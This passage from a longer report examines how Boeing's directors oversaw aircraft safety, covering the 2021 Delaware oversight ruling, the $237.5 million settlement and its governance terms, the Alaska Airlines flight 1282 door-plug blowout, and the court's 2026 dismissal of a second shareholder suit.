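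Directors did not need expertise to notice most of what went wrong at the board. Any of them could have asked why no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, treated a call about 189 deaths as mandatory, or asked for more than five minutes in December. The speed of the changes after March 2019 supports this view. Almost the same group of directors had not discussed MCAS critically in seven and a half years, but did so within seven weeks. They had gained a committee and access to Boeing's engineers, along with a much stronger reason to ask questions.

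A specialist would have been most useful between November 2018 and February 2019. By then the public knew about MCAS, the FAA had described the danger of a false reading, and Boeing was preparing new software. Someone who understood flight controls could have recognised a single point of failure from those facts, without any confidential report. Whether the board would have listened is less certain. Muilenburg was telling it that the aircraft was safe, orders were strong and the share price was at a record. Calhoun later recalled that before the first crash the directors had "never seriously questioned" Muilenburg's strategy because the company was doing so well.

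## The Delaware ruling of 2021 and the settlement

On 7 September 2021, Zurn ruled that the shareholders could continue suing Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. She concluded that, on the facts they alleged, the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and had ignored the warning of the first crash. She did not base that conclusion on the directors' technical knowledge. Two months later, Boeing promised to add another expert to its board as part of a settlement, and no court ever decided whether the directors had broken the law.

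Boeing had its headquarters in Chicago at the time, but it is incorporated in Delaware, like most of the largest American companies, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties.

### Three cases behind the duty of oversight

The modern law on board oversight began with a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The directors did not seem to have known about the payments. In 1996 William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. He also thought that these suits, which lawyers now call Caremark claims, were possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

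In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and described two ways for directors to breach the duty. They can fail completely to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The second usually means ignoring a red flag, which is a warning of wrongdoing or danger that called for action. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won because they had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

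The court also treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, which is worse than carelessness. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can do this for disloyalty. To win damages from directors, shareholders therefore have to show bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sued after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had food-safety procedures, and regulators inspected its plants. But the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety themselves, because it was "mission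 critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The court left boards free to design monitoring systems that suited their business.

### Why most of these suits fail

Bad faith here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, as Zurn (2026) explained when dismissing a later suit against Boeing's board in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Judges start by presuming that directors acted in good faith. A board that reviews a safety report every quarter and misunderstands it each time has probably still acted in good faith, because it tried to monitor safety.

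The law therefore gives directors little reason to acquire safety expertise. A director who recognises a warning and does nothing may have acted in bad faith, but one who reads the same document without seeing the danger has a much better defence.

This was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The claim and any money recovered belong to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue, so shareholders must either ask it to (called making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. Demand is futile if too many directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses.

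Arthur Isman, one of the first shareholders to sue over the MAX, made a demand and thereby conceded that the directors could consider it impartially. The shareholders who eventually led the case made no demand, so to keep control of the case they had to convince Zurn that a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

### From 81 documents to 44,100

Under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can inspect a company's books and records to gather evidence before suing.

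Two shareholders made such requests in April 2019, and Boeing gave one of them 81 documents and the other 389, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). A construction workers' union fund took its request to trial and got more than 41,000 documents, including emails between executives and papers that Boeing had withheld from other shareholders as privileged. Two public pension funds, New York State's and one for Colorado's firefighters and police, then obtained later board minutes and ended up with about 44,100 documents, totalling more than 630,000 pages. The court put these two funds in charge of the suit.

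### The missing system

Zurn compared Boeing's board with Blue Bell's and found similar gaps: no committee for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of it by the full board, and no rule about when managers had to report on it. Managers mostly gave the directors good news about the MAX or discussed strategy, while signs of danger did not reach the board.

The directors pointed to the audit committee's work on risk, the board's discussions of the MAX programme and the FAA's approval of the aircraft. Zurn did not think these amounted to oversight of safety. The audit committee had looked at other risks, and the board's discussions of the MAX were mostly about production and sales. A company can also satisfy a regulator such as the FAA while its directors make no effort of their own to monitor the danger, and Blue Bell's directors had already lost when they used regulatory compliance as a defence.

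The harder question was whether the directors knew they were falling short. No director had admitted neglecting safety on purpose, so Zurn had to infer what they knew. She later explained at the Delaware Court of Chancery hearing that *Marchand* allows a court to infer bad faith from how a company's oversight works, without waiting for lawyers to question directors about their thinking at trial. She also relied on the directors' own words. Calhoun had told newspapers that the board responded quickly to the Lion Air crash. If that was untrue, as the shareholders alleged, his account suggested that the directors knew what a responsible board would have done.

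At this stage Zurn had to draw every reasonable inference in the shareholders' favour, but at trial they would have had to prove this one, which is easy to dispute. A board can lack a safety committee because nobody thought of creating one, and a director who exaggerates after a disaster may have learned only from the disaster what the board should have done.

### Lion Air as a red flag

Zurn also accepted the claim that the directors had ignored a red flag. The Lion Air crash was a warning that something might be wrong with the MAX, but on the alleged facts the board treated it as a publicity and legal problem and put off any investigation of its own.

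Courts rarely second-guess how a board responds to a red flag, and these directors had responded by holding a call and receiving explanations from managers. But Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that this was too passive to count as a good-faith response to 189 deaths.

Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the pension funds, summarised this part of the ruling at the settlement hearing. By his account, the shareholders had supported their allegation that the board was aware, or should have been aware, that its response fell short. The difference would have mattered at trial, because a director who should have known may only have been careless, while one who did know could be liable.

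Zurn dismissed the rest of the suit. The claim against Boeing's executives failed because the shareholders had not shown in enough detail that it would be futile to ask the board to sue them. She also dismissed a claim that the directors were wrong to let Muilenburg leave with share awards he had not yet fully earned.

The directors disputed Zurn's account. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they stressed that she had ruled on a "partial record" and said they were confident about what the full record would show, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks. The law firm Weil noted in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) that the ruling depended on what the board did or "did not document doing". Zurn later reminded the shareholders that she had not found any director liable.

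### What the ruling did not require

Zurn described the directors' careers when she set out the background, but none of her reasons for letting the suit continue concerned their qualifications. The missing committee, agenda items and reports would have counted just as much against a board of aerospace engineers.

Walter Ryan, a shareholder with about $6 million of Boeing stock, objected that the settlement did not do enough to connect the board with people who had flown Boeing's newest aircraft. He wanted someone with that experience, in the air or in a simulator, to sit on the board or report to it regularly. At the settlement hearing, Zurn asked why better reports from engineers and pilots would not achieve the same thing. She said the duty to set up a system does not require directors to have "that technical expertise and knowledge themselves; we look for reporting."

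Ryan's lawyer, Clinton Krislov, replied that a person who does the work can describe it better than people "three levels upward who are relating what they have heard". BP's experience supported him, since its reports had lost their most alarming details as they passed up through management. But his argument was about where the board got its information, and a former pilot on the board would not necessarily have known what test pilots had found in a simulator.

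Delaware's corporation statute barely mentions qualifications. A director must be a human being, and a company can add requirements in its charter or bylaws. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from managers, committees and outside experts, provided the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Boeing's governance principles similarly entitle the board to rely on management's reports and on outside advisers.

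There are good reasons for the law not to require expertise of directors. The right mix of knowledge for a bank's board would be wrong for an aircraft maker's. Judges would have to decide how much a director needs to know about subjects such as flight controls, and they are poorly placed to do that. Most directors would also fail any strict test on most of the subjects that come before them.

But the protection for directors who rely on reports was of little use to Boeing's board, which received no regular reports on aircraft safety before the second crash. In a Delaware court, a board of bankers who receive and discuss a monthly safety report is in a much stronger position than a board of engineers who never ask for one.

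Friedlander read the law more broadly. He told Zurn that *Marchand* had an "expertise aspect" as well as a reporting one, because a company needs at least some directors who understand its most critical risks. Even if directors get the reports, he asked, "do they really understand the significance of them?" The CSB had made the same argument about BP's board. It is a good argument about how oversight works, but Zurn had just said that the legal test concerns reporting, and the requirement for expertise came from the agreement Friedlander's clients had negotiated, not from *Marchand*.

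### How the two sides settled

The two sides met with a mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, four days before Zurn ruled. The talks moved quickly once she had ruled, and after four more sessions the two sides reached a settlement in principle on 6 October. They filed the agreement on 5 November, and Zurn approved it at a hearing on 23 February 2022.

Boeing (2021) told shareholders in an official notice that the directors' insurers had agreed to pay $237.5 million, less legal fees, to the company itself. NDTV (2021) reported that the agreement did not require Boeing to admit negligence. The shareholders' lawyers asked for $18.26 million in fees, which would leave Boeing about $219 million. Friedlander called the settlement by far the largest of a Caremark claim in Delaware. It came to only about 40 cents for each of Boeing's 587 million shares, and about 1 percent of what the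 MAX affair had cost the company.

The shareholders were still far from winning when they settled. Explaining their decision, their lawyer, Friedlander, said it would be "very difficult" to prove that directors were liable for what happened before the Lion Air crash. The shareholders would have had to show that the directors acted in bad faith and that a proper oversight system would have caught the fault in time. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger but worth less, because Boeing would have had to ground and repair the aircraft anyway. Boeing could recover only the extra costs caused by the delay, such as those of the second crash and a longer grounding.

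The shareholders also expected the board to appoint a special committee to take over the case. That would have paused the suit, perhaps for a long time, while legal costs used up the insurance. The evidence also had gaps, because Boeing had blacked out legal advice and nobody knew what directors would say under oath about conversations the documents did not record.

### What Boeing agreed to change

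Because insurance limited the money available, the pension funds prioritized changing how Boeing was run. They negotiated these changes separately, mostly with Boeing and its lawyers. New York's fund had nine full-time specialists in corporate governance, several of whom helped draft the proposals.

The settlement required Boeing to elect another director with relevant expertise within a year and to have at least three such directors in total, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. Boeing's bylaws also had to bar the same person from being both chair and chief executive. The two jobs were already separate, but the bylaw made it harder to combine them again.

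Several terms dealt with how information reached the board. The Aerospace Safety Committee, which the directors had created in August 2019, would consist only of independent directors and receive safety reports at least twice a year. These would cover important communications with the FAA and concerns employees raised through internal channels. The committee would pass its findings to the full board, and the chief aerospace safety officer would also report to the board at least twice a year. Boeing agreed to publish more about its safety work and to consider safety when setting executives' pay.

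The most original term was an ombudsperson, a neutral official who would hear concerns in confidence from the Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf and who might face pressure from their own managers. The ombudsperson would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms. But the clause reproduced by Ombuds Blog (2021) shows that the ombudsperson would also meet the safety committee at least once a year without managers present, and could go to it at any time if management was not dealing with a problem adequately.

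This would have addressed one of the failures in the MAX case more directly than a new director could. The Renton factory manager's 2018 warning never reached the board, and an expert on the board would not have seen it either unless such warnings had a way to get past senior executives.

### A loose definition of expertise

Under the settlement, at least three directors must bring "knowledge, experience, and/or expertise with aviation/aerospace, engineering, and/or product safety oversight". A director can therefore qualify with only knowledge of, or experience in, one of these fields. A civil engineer who has spent a career building bridges would qualify through knowledge of engineering, and a former airline finance chief through experience with aviation. Three such directors would satisfy the clause even if none of them knew how a flight-control system can fail or how the FAA certifies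 one.

The clause also does not require the three directors to be independent, so a chief executive who is an engineer can be one of them. In March 2019 Boeing credited four of its nominees with aerospace expertise, so by Boeing's count the board that failed to question the MAX would have met the standard.

Friedlander seems to have had a stricter test in mind, because he told Zurn that only two directors qualified at the time of the settlement. Calhoun had run a jet-engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run an airline, and Stayce Harris, a retired general, had spent 10,000 hours flying Boeing 747s. On a plain reading, all three had experience with aviation, so the minimum of three required little of a board that already included them, although Boeing still had to add a director.

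The CSB's 2007 recommendation to BP was much narrower, calling for a non-executive director who knew both refinery operations and process safety. An equivalent clause for Boeing might have required an independent director with professional experience in aircraft design and safety assessment. The settlement came slightly closer to this with its requirement that safety committee members have relevant knowledge or experience in fields such as aviation, safety systems or product design, but only "to the extent possible".

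A narrow definition would have left the board with fewer candidates. The people who know most about certifying airliners have often worked for Boeing, its suppliers or its main competitor, and Boeing's rules bar the employees and directors of significant competitors and suppliers from its board. But the loose wording meant that the value of the promise depended almost entirely on whom the board chose.

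The governance terms had to stay in place for at least four years, and the ombudsperson for five. If the four years ran from the final judgment of 22 March 2022, they ended in March 2026. The board can amend its governance principles without a shareholder vote, but the June 2026 version still contains the clause about three directors.

### Hindsight, paperwork and insurance

A common criticism of suits like this is that they judge directors by hindsight, since any gap in oversight can look like a cause after a crash. Delaware's judges share this concern and have often warned against second-guessing business decisions that turned out badly. In Boeing's case, the criticism applies more to the claim about the board's response to the Lion Air crash than to the claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety. Anyone could have checked in 2017 whether the board had a safety committee or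 received regular safety reports, and several airlines' boards already had such committees. But shareholders sue only after a disaster. Many boards may have the same gaps at companies that have never had an accident, so we cannot tell from such cases how much the gaps contributed.

Another criticism is that a board can largely protect itself from liability by creating a committee, scheduling reports and keeping good minutes, even if no director ever asks a difficult question. Weil's observation about what the board did not document supports this criticism, since a company's lawyers can improve the minutes without improving the oversight. The best reply is that directors rarely ask good questions about a subject they never discuss. A regular report on aircraft safety would not have guaranteed that a director asked about the sensor, but without one, the directors were very unlikely to ask.

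Ryan and his lawyer's third criticism was that directors who do not pay have little reason to change. The insurers paid only 43 percent of the $550 million in available cover, and the directors paid nothing. Krislov thought Muilenburg, who he said had left with $62 million, could have paid about $1 million as a signal to other directors.

Friedlander answered that the likeliest defendants had nowhere near $550 million between them. He said they would not have agreed to a settlement that included both insurance and personal payments, so demanding both could have cost Boeing the whole settlement. He asked whether Caroline Kennedy, who joined the board only in 2017, should have her entire personal wealth at stake. Krislov replied that he had meant Muilenburg and Calhoun, whose conduct was quite different from Kennedy's.

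Zurn suggested a different answer, which she called "half-baked". *Marchand* had already made it easier for shareholders to hold directors liable when a mission-critical risk is involved, so also requiring directors to pay personally might count the same factor twice.

The critics are largely right that damages do little to deter directors who expect insurers to pay. The threat of exposure is probably a stronger deterrent. The suit made public what Boeing's directors wrote to each other after 189 people died, and few directors would want strangers to read their emails. But this deterrent depends on shareholders being able to get the emails.

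### Oversight suits since 2021

These suits remained hard to win after the Boeing ruling. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one over cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds and another over gas explosions in Massachusetts. Judges have increasingly distinguished between legal risks and ordinary business risks. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over how much business risk to accept.

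Zurn applied these limits to Boeing itself on 13 August 2026, when she dismissed a second suit. Shareholders had filed it after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, injuring several people.

| | Ruling of 2021 | Ruling of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None until 2019 | In place throughout |
| Aircraft safety on the full board's agenda | Not regularly | At every meeting |
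| Main alleged red flags | The Lion Air crash | Dozens of routine reports on manufacturing problems |
| Directors' expertise | Described in the background; no part in the reasoning | Described in the background; no part in the reasoning |
| Result | Main claim against directors went ahead | Whole suit dismissed |

This time the board had a system, so the shareholders argued that it had ignored warnings. They filled 95 pages of their complaint with examples from reports the board had received. Zurn replied that if every report of a problem were a red flag, directors would be at risk for doing what *Caremark* requires. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and it has to resemble what later went wrong. Reports of debris left inside aircraft, for example, were not a warning about missing bolts. She called the other reports yellow flags at most.

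One of Zurn's examples shows how little the law requires of directors once they have a reporting system. Boeing employees were sometimes certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023 managers told the audit committee that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". She considered this an ongoing risk that management was addressing rather than a warning that required the board to act.

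A director with long experience in aircraft factories might have been less patient after two years without progress. BP's safety committee had received fairly similar reports before Texas City. Under the 2026 standard, a Delaware court would probably have dismissed a suit against that committee's directors too.

The shareholders also argued that the board had acted in bad faith by approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. They compared this with a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to save money. Zurn rejected the comparison because production targets are a business decision and Boeing had sometimes delayed increases when it found defects.

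In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to get evidence by amending Section 220 to list the books and records that they can normally inspect. The list includes bylaws, annual financial statements, directors' independence questionnaires, minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. It does not include ordinary emails. A court can order a company to hand over other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and provides clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. As an exception, if a company does not have some of the listed records, such as minutes, a court can order it to produce other records in their place.

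The shareholders lost the second Boeing suit because of what their documents contained, not because of the amendment. They had obtained the documents and filed the suit by February 2025, before the change.

The first suit would probably have looked quite different under the new rules. The pension funds could still have used committee charters, agendas and minutes to show that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety. They would have had more trouble showing how the board responded to the Lion Air crash, because much of that evidence was in emails, such as Duberstein's complaint about the press and Collins's suggestion that the board devote a meeting to quality. They might have obtained the talking points for the November 2018 call, since nobody took minutes. But a company that keeps complete minutes of its formal meetings can now usually withhold its directors' emails, even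 if they are the best evidence of whether the directors understood a warning.

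## Boeing's board since the settlement, 2022 to 2026

By the end of 2022, Boeing's board had a safety committee and several directors who had made their careers in aircraft, engineering or dangerous technology. Just over a year later, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place. This makes Boeing a better test of expert directors than BP was between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, when BP's experts arrived too late or came from the wrong field.

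### The new directors

Ten independent directors have joined the board since 2019, and nine were still serving in March 2026, according to Boeing's *Schedule 14A*, the notice it sent shareholders that month. The table lists the current directors appointed since 2019 whose careers had most to do with aerospace, engineering or safety.

| Director | Joined | Background | On the safety committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
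| John Richardson | 2019 | Admiral; ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme | Yes |
| Akhil Johri | 2020 | Finance chief of United Technologies, an aerospace supplier | No |
| Steven Mollenkopf | 2020 | Electrical engineer; ran the chip maker Qualcomm | No; chairs the board |
| Stayce Harris | 2021 | Airline pilot; inspector general of the US Air Force | Yes |
| David Joyce | 2021 | Mechanical engineer; ran GE Aviation, which makes jet engines | Yes; chairs it |
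| David Gitlin | 2022 | President of the aircraft-parts maker Collins Aerospace Systems | Yes |
| Kelly Ortberg | 2024 | Mechanical engineer; ran the avionics maker Rockwell Collins | No; chief executive |
| Bradley Tilden | 2025 | Ran Alaska Airlines; licensed airline pilot | Yes |

The settlement required at least three directors with relevant expertise. Boeing now credits six of its 12 directors with "in-depth aerospace expertise" and eight with expertise in safety, a category absent from its 2019 chart of directors' skills. But it gives credit generously, listing Johri under aerospace after a career in finance and Robert Bradway, who runs the drug company Amgen, under safety. It also counts Mortimer Buckley, the former head of the investment firm Vanguard, as a leader in engineering or technology.

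Even on a strict count, the board is much stronger than it was in 2018. Joyce spent more than a decade designing and building jet engines before he became a manager. Richardson was responsible for over 100 nuclear power plants on warships. Frank Bowman, the Baker Panel member who joined BP's board, had held the same job before him.

Most of the aviation experts on Boeing's board had retired from its suppliers and customers. They know the business well and no longer depend on it for a salary, which eases the conflict between expertise and independence, but they may still think much as Boeing's managers do. Tilden, whose election Boeing (2025) announced in December, came from Alaska Airlines, which operated the aircraft that lost its panel, but he had left the airline by the time of the accident.

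Four of the safety committee's five members in March 2026 had joined the board before that accident. Joyce and Gitlin had both run businesses that made complicated aircraft parts, so their experience was close to what a board would want for judging a problem in an aircraft factory.

### The safety committee's work

The Aerospace Safety Committee met 16 times in 2025, more often than any other committee and almost twice as often as the full board. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer reports to it at every regular meeting. The committee also reviews a register of the main risks managers have identified through the company's safety management system. This system is a set of routines for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking whether the remedies work.

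Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) also requires the committee to review, at least twice a year, FAA orders about unsafe conditions in Boeing's aircraft and the company's handling of reports to Speak Up, its portal for employees' concerns. The committee advises on choosing and removing the ombudsperson, and it can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. It also provides a private forum for executives such as the chief engineer and the vice presidents of quality and manufacturing.

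At each meeting, managers must tell the committee about any significant safety event since the last one and give directors enough information to understand how managers decided what to do. If Boeing had followed such a rule in 2018, it could not have covered the Lion Air crash and other legal matters in five minutes of a December meeting.

These arrangements fix most of the gaps that the Delaware court found in the board's earlier oversight. But the risk register can include only risks that someone has noticed and reported, and records of near misses at Texas City had the same limit.

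### Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was about six minutes out of Portland, Oregon, and climbing through 14,830 feet when it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline does not need. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, but the air rushing out of the cabin pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old in the row in front. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

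The NTSB traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton. In September 2023, workers there removed four bolts and opened the plug so that others could repair rivets in the frame beside it. Boeing's rules required them to record the removal, which would have prompted inspectors to check the plug afterwards, but nobody did. Other workers closed the plug the next day without the bolts, and nobody inspected it. On later flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch until it came free of the fittings that held it in.

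Investigators never learned who had done the work. Even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

The fault arose because someone forgot or did not know about a step in an unusual job, and the factory's safeguards did not catch the mistake. Unlike the MCAS fault, it involved no subtle engineering that a specialist might have recognised from a description. The useful question for directors is therefore whether they could have known that those safeguards were weak.

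### What employees told the FAA's experts

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* was published seven weeks after the blowout. Congress had ordered this review of Boeing's safety management in 2020 in response to the MAX crashes. A panel of outside and government experts interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. The panel had begun work in March 2023, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents, so its evidence was mostly about Boeing before flight 1282.

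The panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. The company's written procedures met international standards, but many employees did not understand their part in them and doubted that the effort would last. The panel asked for evidence that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, but found none that matched the company's description of its commitment.

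The panel found that employees distrusted the anonymity of the Speak Up reporting system and preferred to take safety concerns to their managers. It could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and managers did not consistently enter the concerns in the safety management system. A manager might also have to investigate a report from their own part of the company. The safety committee was therefore reviewing a reporting system that employees preferred not to use, and directors who saw few reports could not tell whether the factory had few problems or workers were reporting them elsewhere.

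The panel also found that pilots' views did not consistently reach top decision-makers, because whether they did depended on which executives were in charge. Harris's appointment brought a pilot's perspective to the board without giving Boeing's own pilots a reliable way to be heard.

The panel said much less about the directors. It interviewed one of them, and its section on the board relies on the notice Boeing sent shareholders in 2023. From this it calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022, or five percentage points of a payout that came to 116 percent of target. At Texas City, 10 percent of managers' bonuses had depended on safety. Boeing's executives also had to complete safety training as part of their long-term incentive scheme, but completing a course is a weak test of how well someone manages risk.

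The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel recommended that Boeing collect safety feedback from outsiders such as airlines more systematically and share the results with the board's safety committee, but it did not recommend putting more experts on the board.

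### What senior managers knew about the factory

The NTSB concluded its inquiry in June 2025. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for ineffective supervision. The best evidence about senior management in the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concerns the instruction on when workers should record a removal.

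The instruction was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than guidance on when it applied. Boeing had known for at least ten years that people were not following it properly, as several sets of figures show.

| Sign of trouble with the instruction | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive revisions | 11 | 2013–2023 |
| Compliance problems that Boeing disclosed or the FAA found | 16 | 2018–2023 |
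| Alerts reminding staff of the rules | 12 | 2020–2023 |
| Employees' reports to Speak Up | 35 | January 2019–April 2024 |

The NTSB found that Boeing's senior leaders already knew about the problems with the instruction and on-the-job training. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing had started a formal risk review of the instruction, which was still under way when the accident happened. The safety management system had therefore detected part of the problem, but managers did not act in time. The NTSB called the system "immature" and concluded that it had not identified the risk of an aircraft leaving the factory in this condition.

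Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, went further and said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

The NTSB did not extend this criticism to the directors in its summary of findings. Its *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* contains 19 new recommendations, eight of them addressed to Boeing but none specifically to its board. The NTSB also asked the FAA to convene another independent panel, this time to review safety culture throughout Boeing's airliner business. The NTSB had planned to survey employees itself, but a seven-week strike intervened, and investigators decided that answers collected afterwards would be poor evidence of what the factory was like in September 2023. They therefore reached no conclusion about whether pressure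 to keep production moving had contributed.

### What expert directors could have changed

The parts-removal instruction would have been hard to pick out as a warning beforehand, though it looks obvious in hindsight. Sixteen compliance problems in six years is fewer than three a year across all of Boeing's production lines. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton alone and did not specifically mention this instruction in any of them, so a director who read the whole list would not have found the problem there.

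Directors would have done better to ask which problems kept coming back after managers said they had fixed them. They had some reason to ask, since the audit committee heard in 2023 that managers were making little progress with incorrectly certified manufacturing steps. Someone who had run a factory would probably see 11 revisions of one instruction as a sign that the instruction itself was bad. Similarly, the NTSB later told Boeing to find the root causes of recurring problems and check whether its corrective actions worked.

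No published document shows whether Joyce, Gitlin or anyone else on the safety committee asked such a question. If they did, managers could truthfully have answered that a risk review was under way. A persistent director would then have asked when the review would finish and what would protect the aircraft until then.

Managers had spent a decade adding clarifications to the instruction, but they began removing them within a few months of treating the problem as urgent. Boeing started simplifying the instruction in February or March 2024, issued a revised version that June, and later reported that it had cut the document's length by half. Directors can influence what managers treat as urgent, so an expert on the board could probably have done the most good by getting them to prioritize this problem sooner.

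The board had even clearer control over pay. Directors approve the formula for executives' bonuses, and they could have raised safety's share of the bonus and improved how safety was measured without anyone's permission. At least three of the experts now on the safety committee were already directors in 2022, when product safety counted for so little. A larger share would have helped only if Boeing measured safety well, and the FAA's experts found that the company often counted how many people had finished a course without testing what they had learned.

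Other conditions in the factory would have taken years to change. Many experienced workers had left, and their replacements learned through unstructured on-the-job training. Opening a door plug was a rare task, and nobody who had done it before was on duty when workers opened or closed this one. Boeing could rewrite its instructions in months, but a new mechanic needs years to gain enough experience with rare jobs. The FAA's experts found a similar loss of experience among engineers, many of whom had retired or left during the pandemic.

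The board could have compensated for this inexperience by slowing production, which would have been expensive but would have given the remaining experts more time to supervise each job. After the blowout, the FAA made part of this decision for the board by stopping Boeing from expanding production of the MAX.

A board can redraw reporting lines in one meeting but cannot make people follow them. After the MAX crashes, Boeing moved the engineers who approve designs for the FAA into a separate organisation to protect them from pressure. Several years later, some told the expert panel that they rarely spoke to their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Others still feared that raising concerns would harm their careers. Employees' distrust of Speak Up was a similar problem. Directors could require managers to protect people who used it, but employees would not trust that protection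 until they saw it work.

### Prosecutors, shareholders and the second lawsuit

In May 2025 Boeing reached a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors drop a case in exchange for the company's promises. The board assigned the audit committee to review Boeing's obligations under the agreement. The committee also reviewed investigations of whistleblowers' allegations.

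There is a good case for this, because these are legal matters and the audit committee oversees legal compliance. But a whistleblower's complaint about a factory may also be a warning about the aircraft built there. Gitlin is the only director on both committees. Lynn Good, another member of the audit committee, once chaired the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes safety in nuclear plants. Each committee sends its minutes to the full board, so the safety experts can at least read what the audit committee discussed.

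Boeing says it spoke in 2025 to investors who held about 42 percent of its shares, and that safety, risk oversight and the board's membership were among the main subjects. It lists Tilden's election among its responses to their feedback. This is the company's own account of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of how satisfied investors were. Shareholders put two proposals on the ballot for the April 2026 meeting, one for a board committee on access for disabled people and one for a shareholder right to act without a meeting. Neither was about aircraft safety or directors' expertise, and the board opposed both.

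In August 2026, the Delaware court dismissed the lawsuit over flight 1282, basing its decision on the board's reporting system. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a more demanding group of experts would have made better use of the reports.

### Signs of improvement by 2026

Boeing's own figures suggest that its factories have improved since the blowout. By early 2026, it reported that "traveled work" on the 737, meaning jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moves to the next stage, had fallen 75 percent since March 2024. The rivet repair beside the door plug on flight 1282 was one such job. Boeing also reported 45 percent fewer defects in 737 fuselages from Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier it has since bought. More than 5,000 employees had enrolled in its basic training centre.

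The FAA seems to have regained some confidence in Boeing too. It has allowed the company to issue some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft fit to fly, which FAA inspectors would otherwise issue. In 2025 Boeing delivered 600 airliners, the most since 2018.

The factory figures are better measures than injury rates, but Boeing reports most of them as percentages without saying how many defects or unfinished jobs remain, and measuring from March 2024, when the factory was in crisis, makes progress look greater. Funk (2025) reported in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing* that Homendy thought safety had improved under Ortberg but more remained to be done. Other NTSB members wanted the whole workforce to understand Boeing's safety plan as well as its executives did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug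 flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

The flight 1282 accident shows that a board can have several experts and a dedicated committee and still oversee a factory with serious, long-known weaknesses. It does not show that the expert directors achieved nothing. Most had been on the board for about two to four years when workers left out the bolts, and the problem with the instruction was at least ten years old. Nobody knows how many other faults the directors helped to prevent, or whether a board without them would have done worse.

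Crediting the directors with the improvement since then would be equally hasty. The safety committee has nearly the same members as before the blowout, so a sudden gain in expertise cannot explain why the factories got better. Other causes are more likely. The FAA stopped the expansion of MAX production and sent more inspectors, Ortberg replaced David Calhoun as chief executive, and managers had a frightening accident to respond to. The directors did choose Ortberg, though, and those who had run aerospace companies were well placed to judge whether he could run Boeing.

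## Studies of whether expert directors reduce risk

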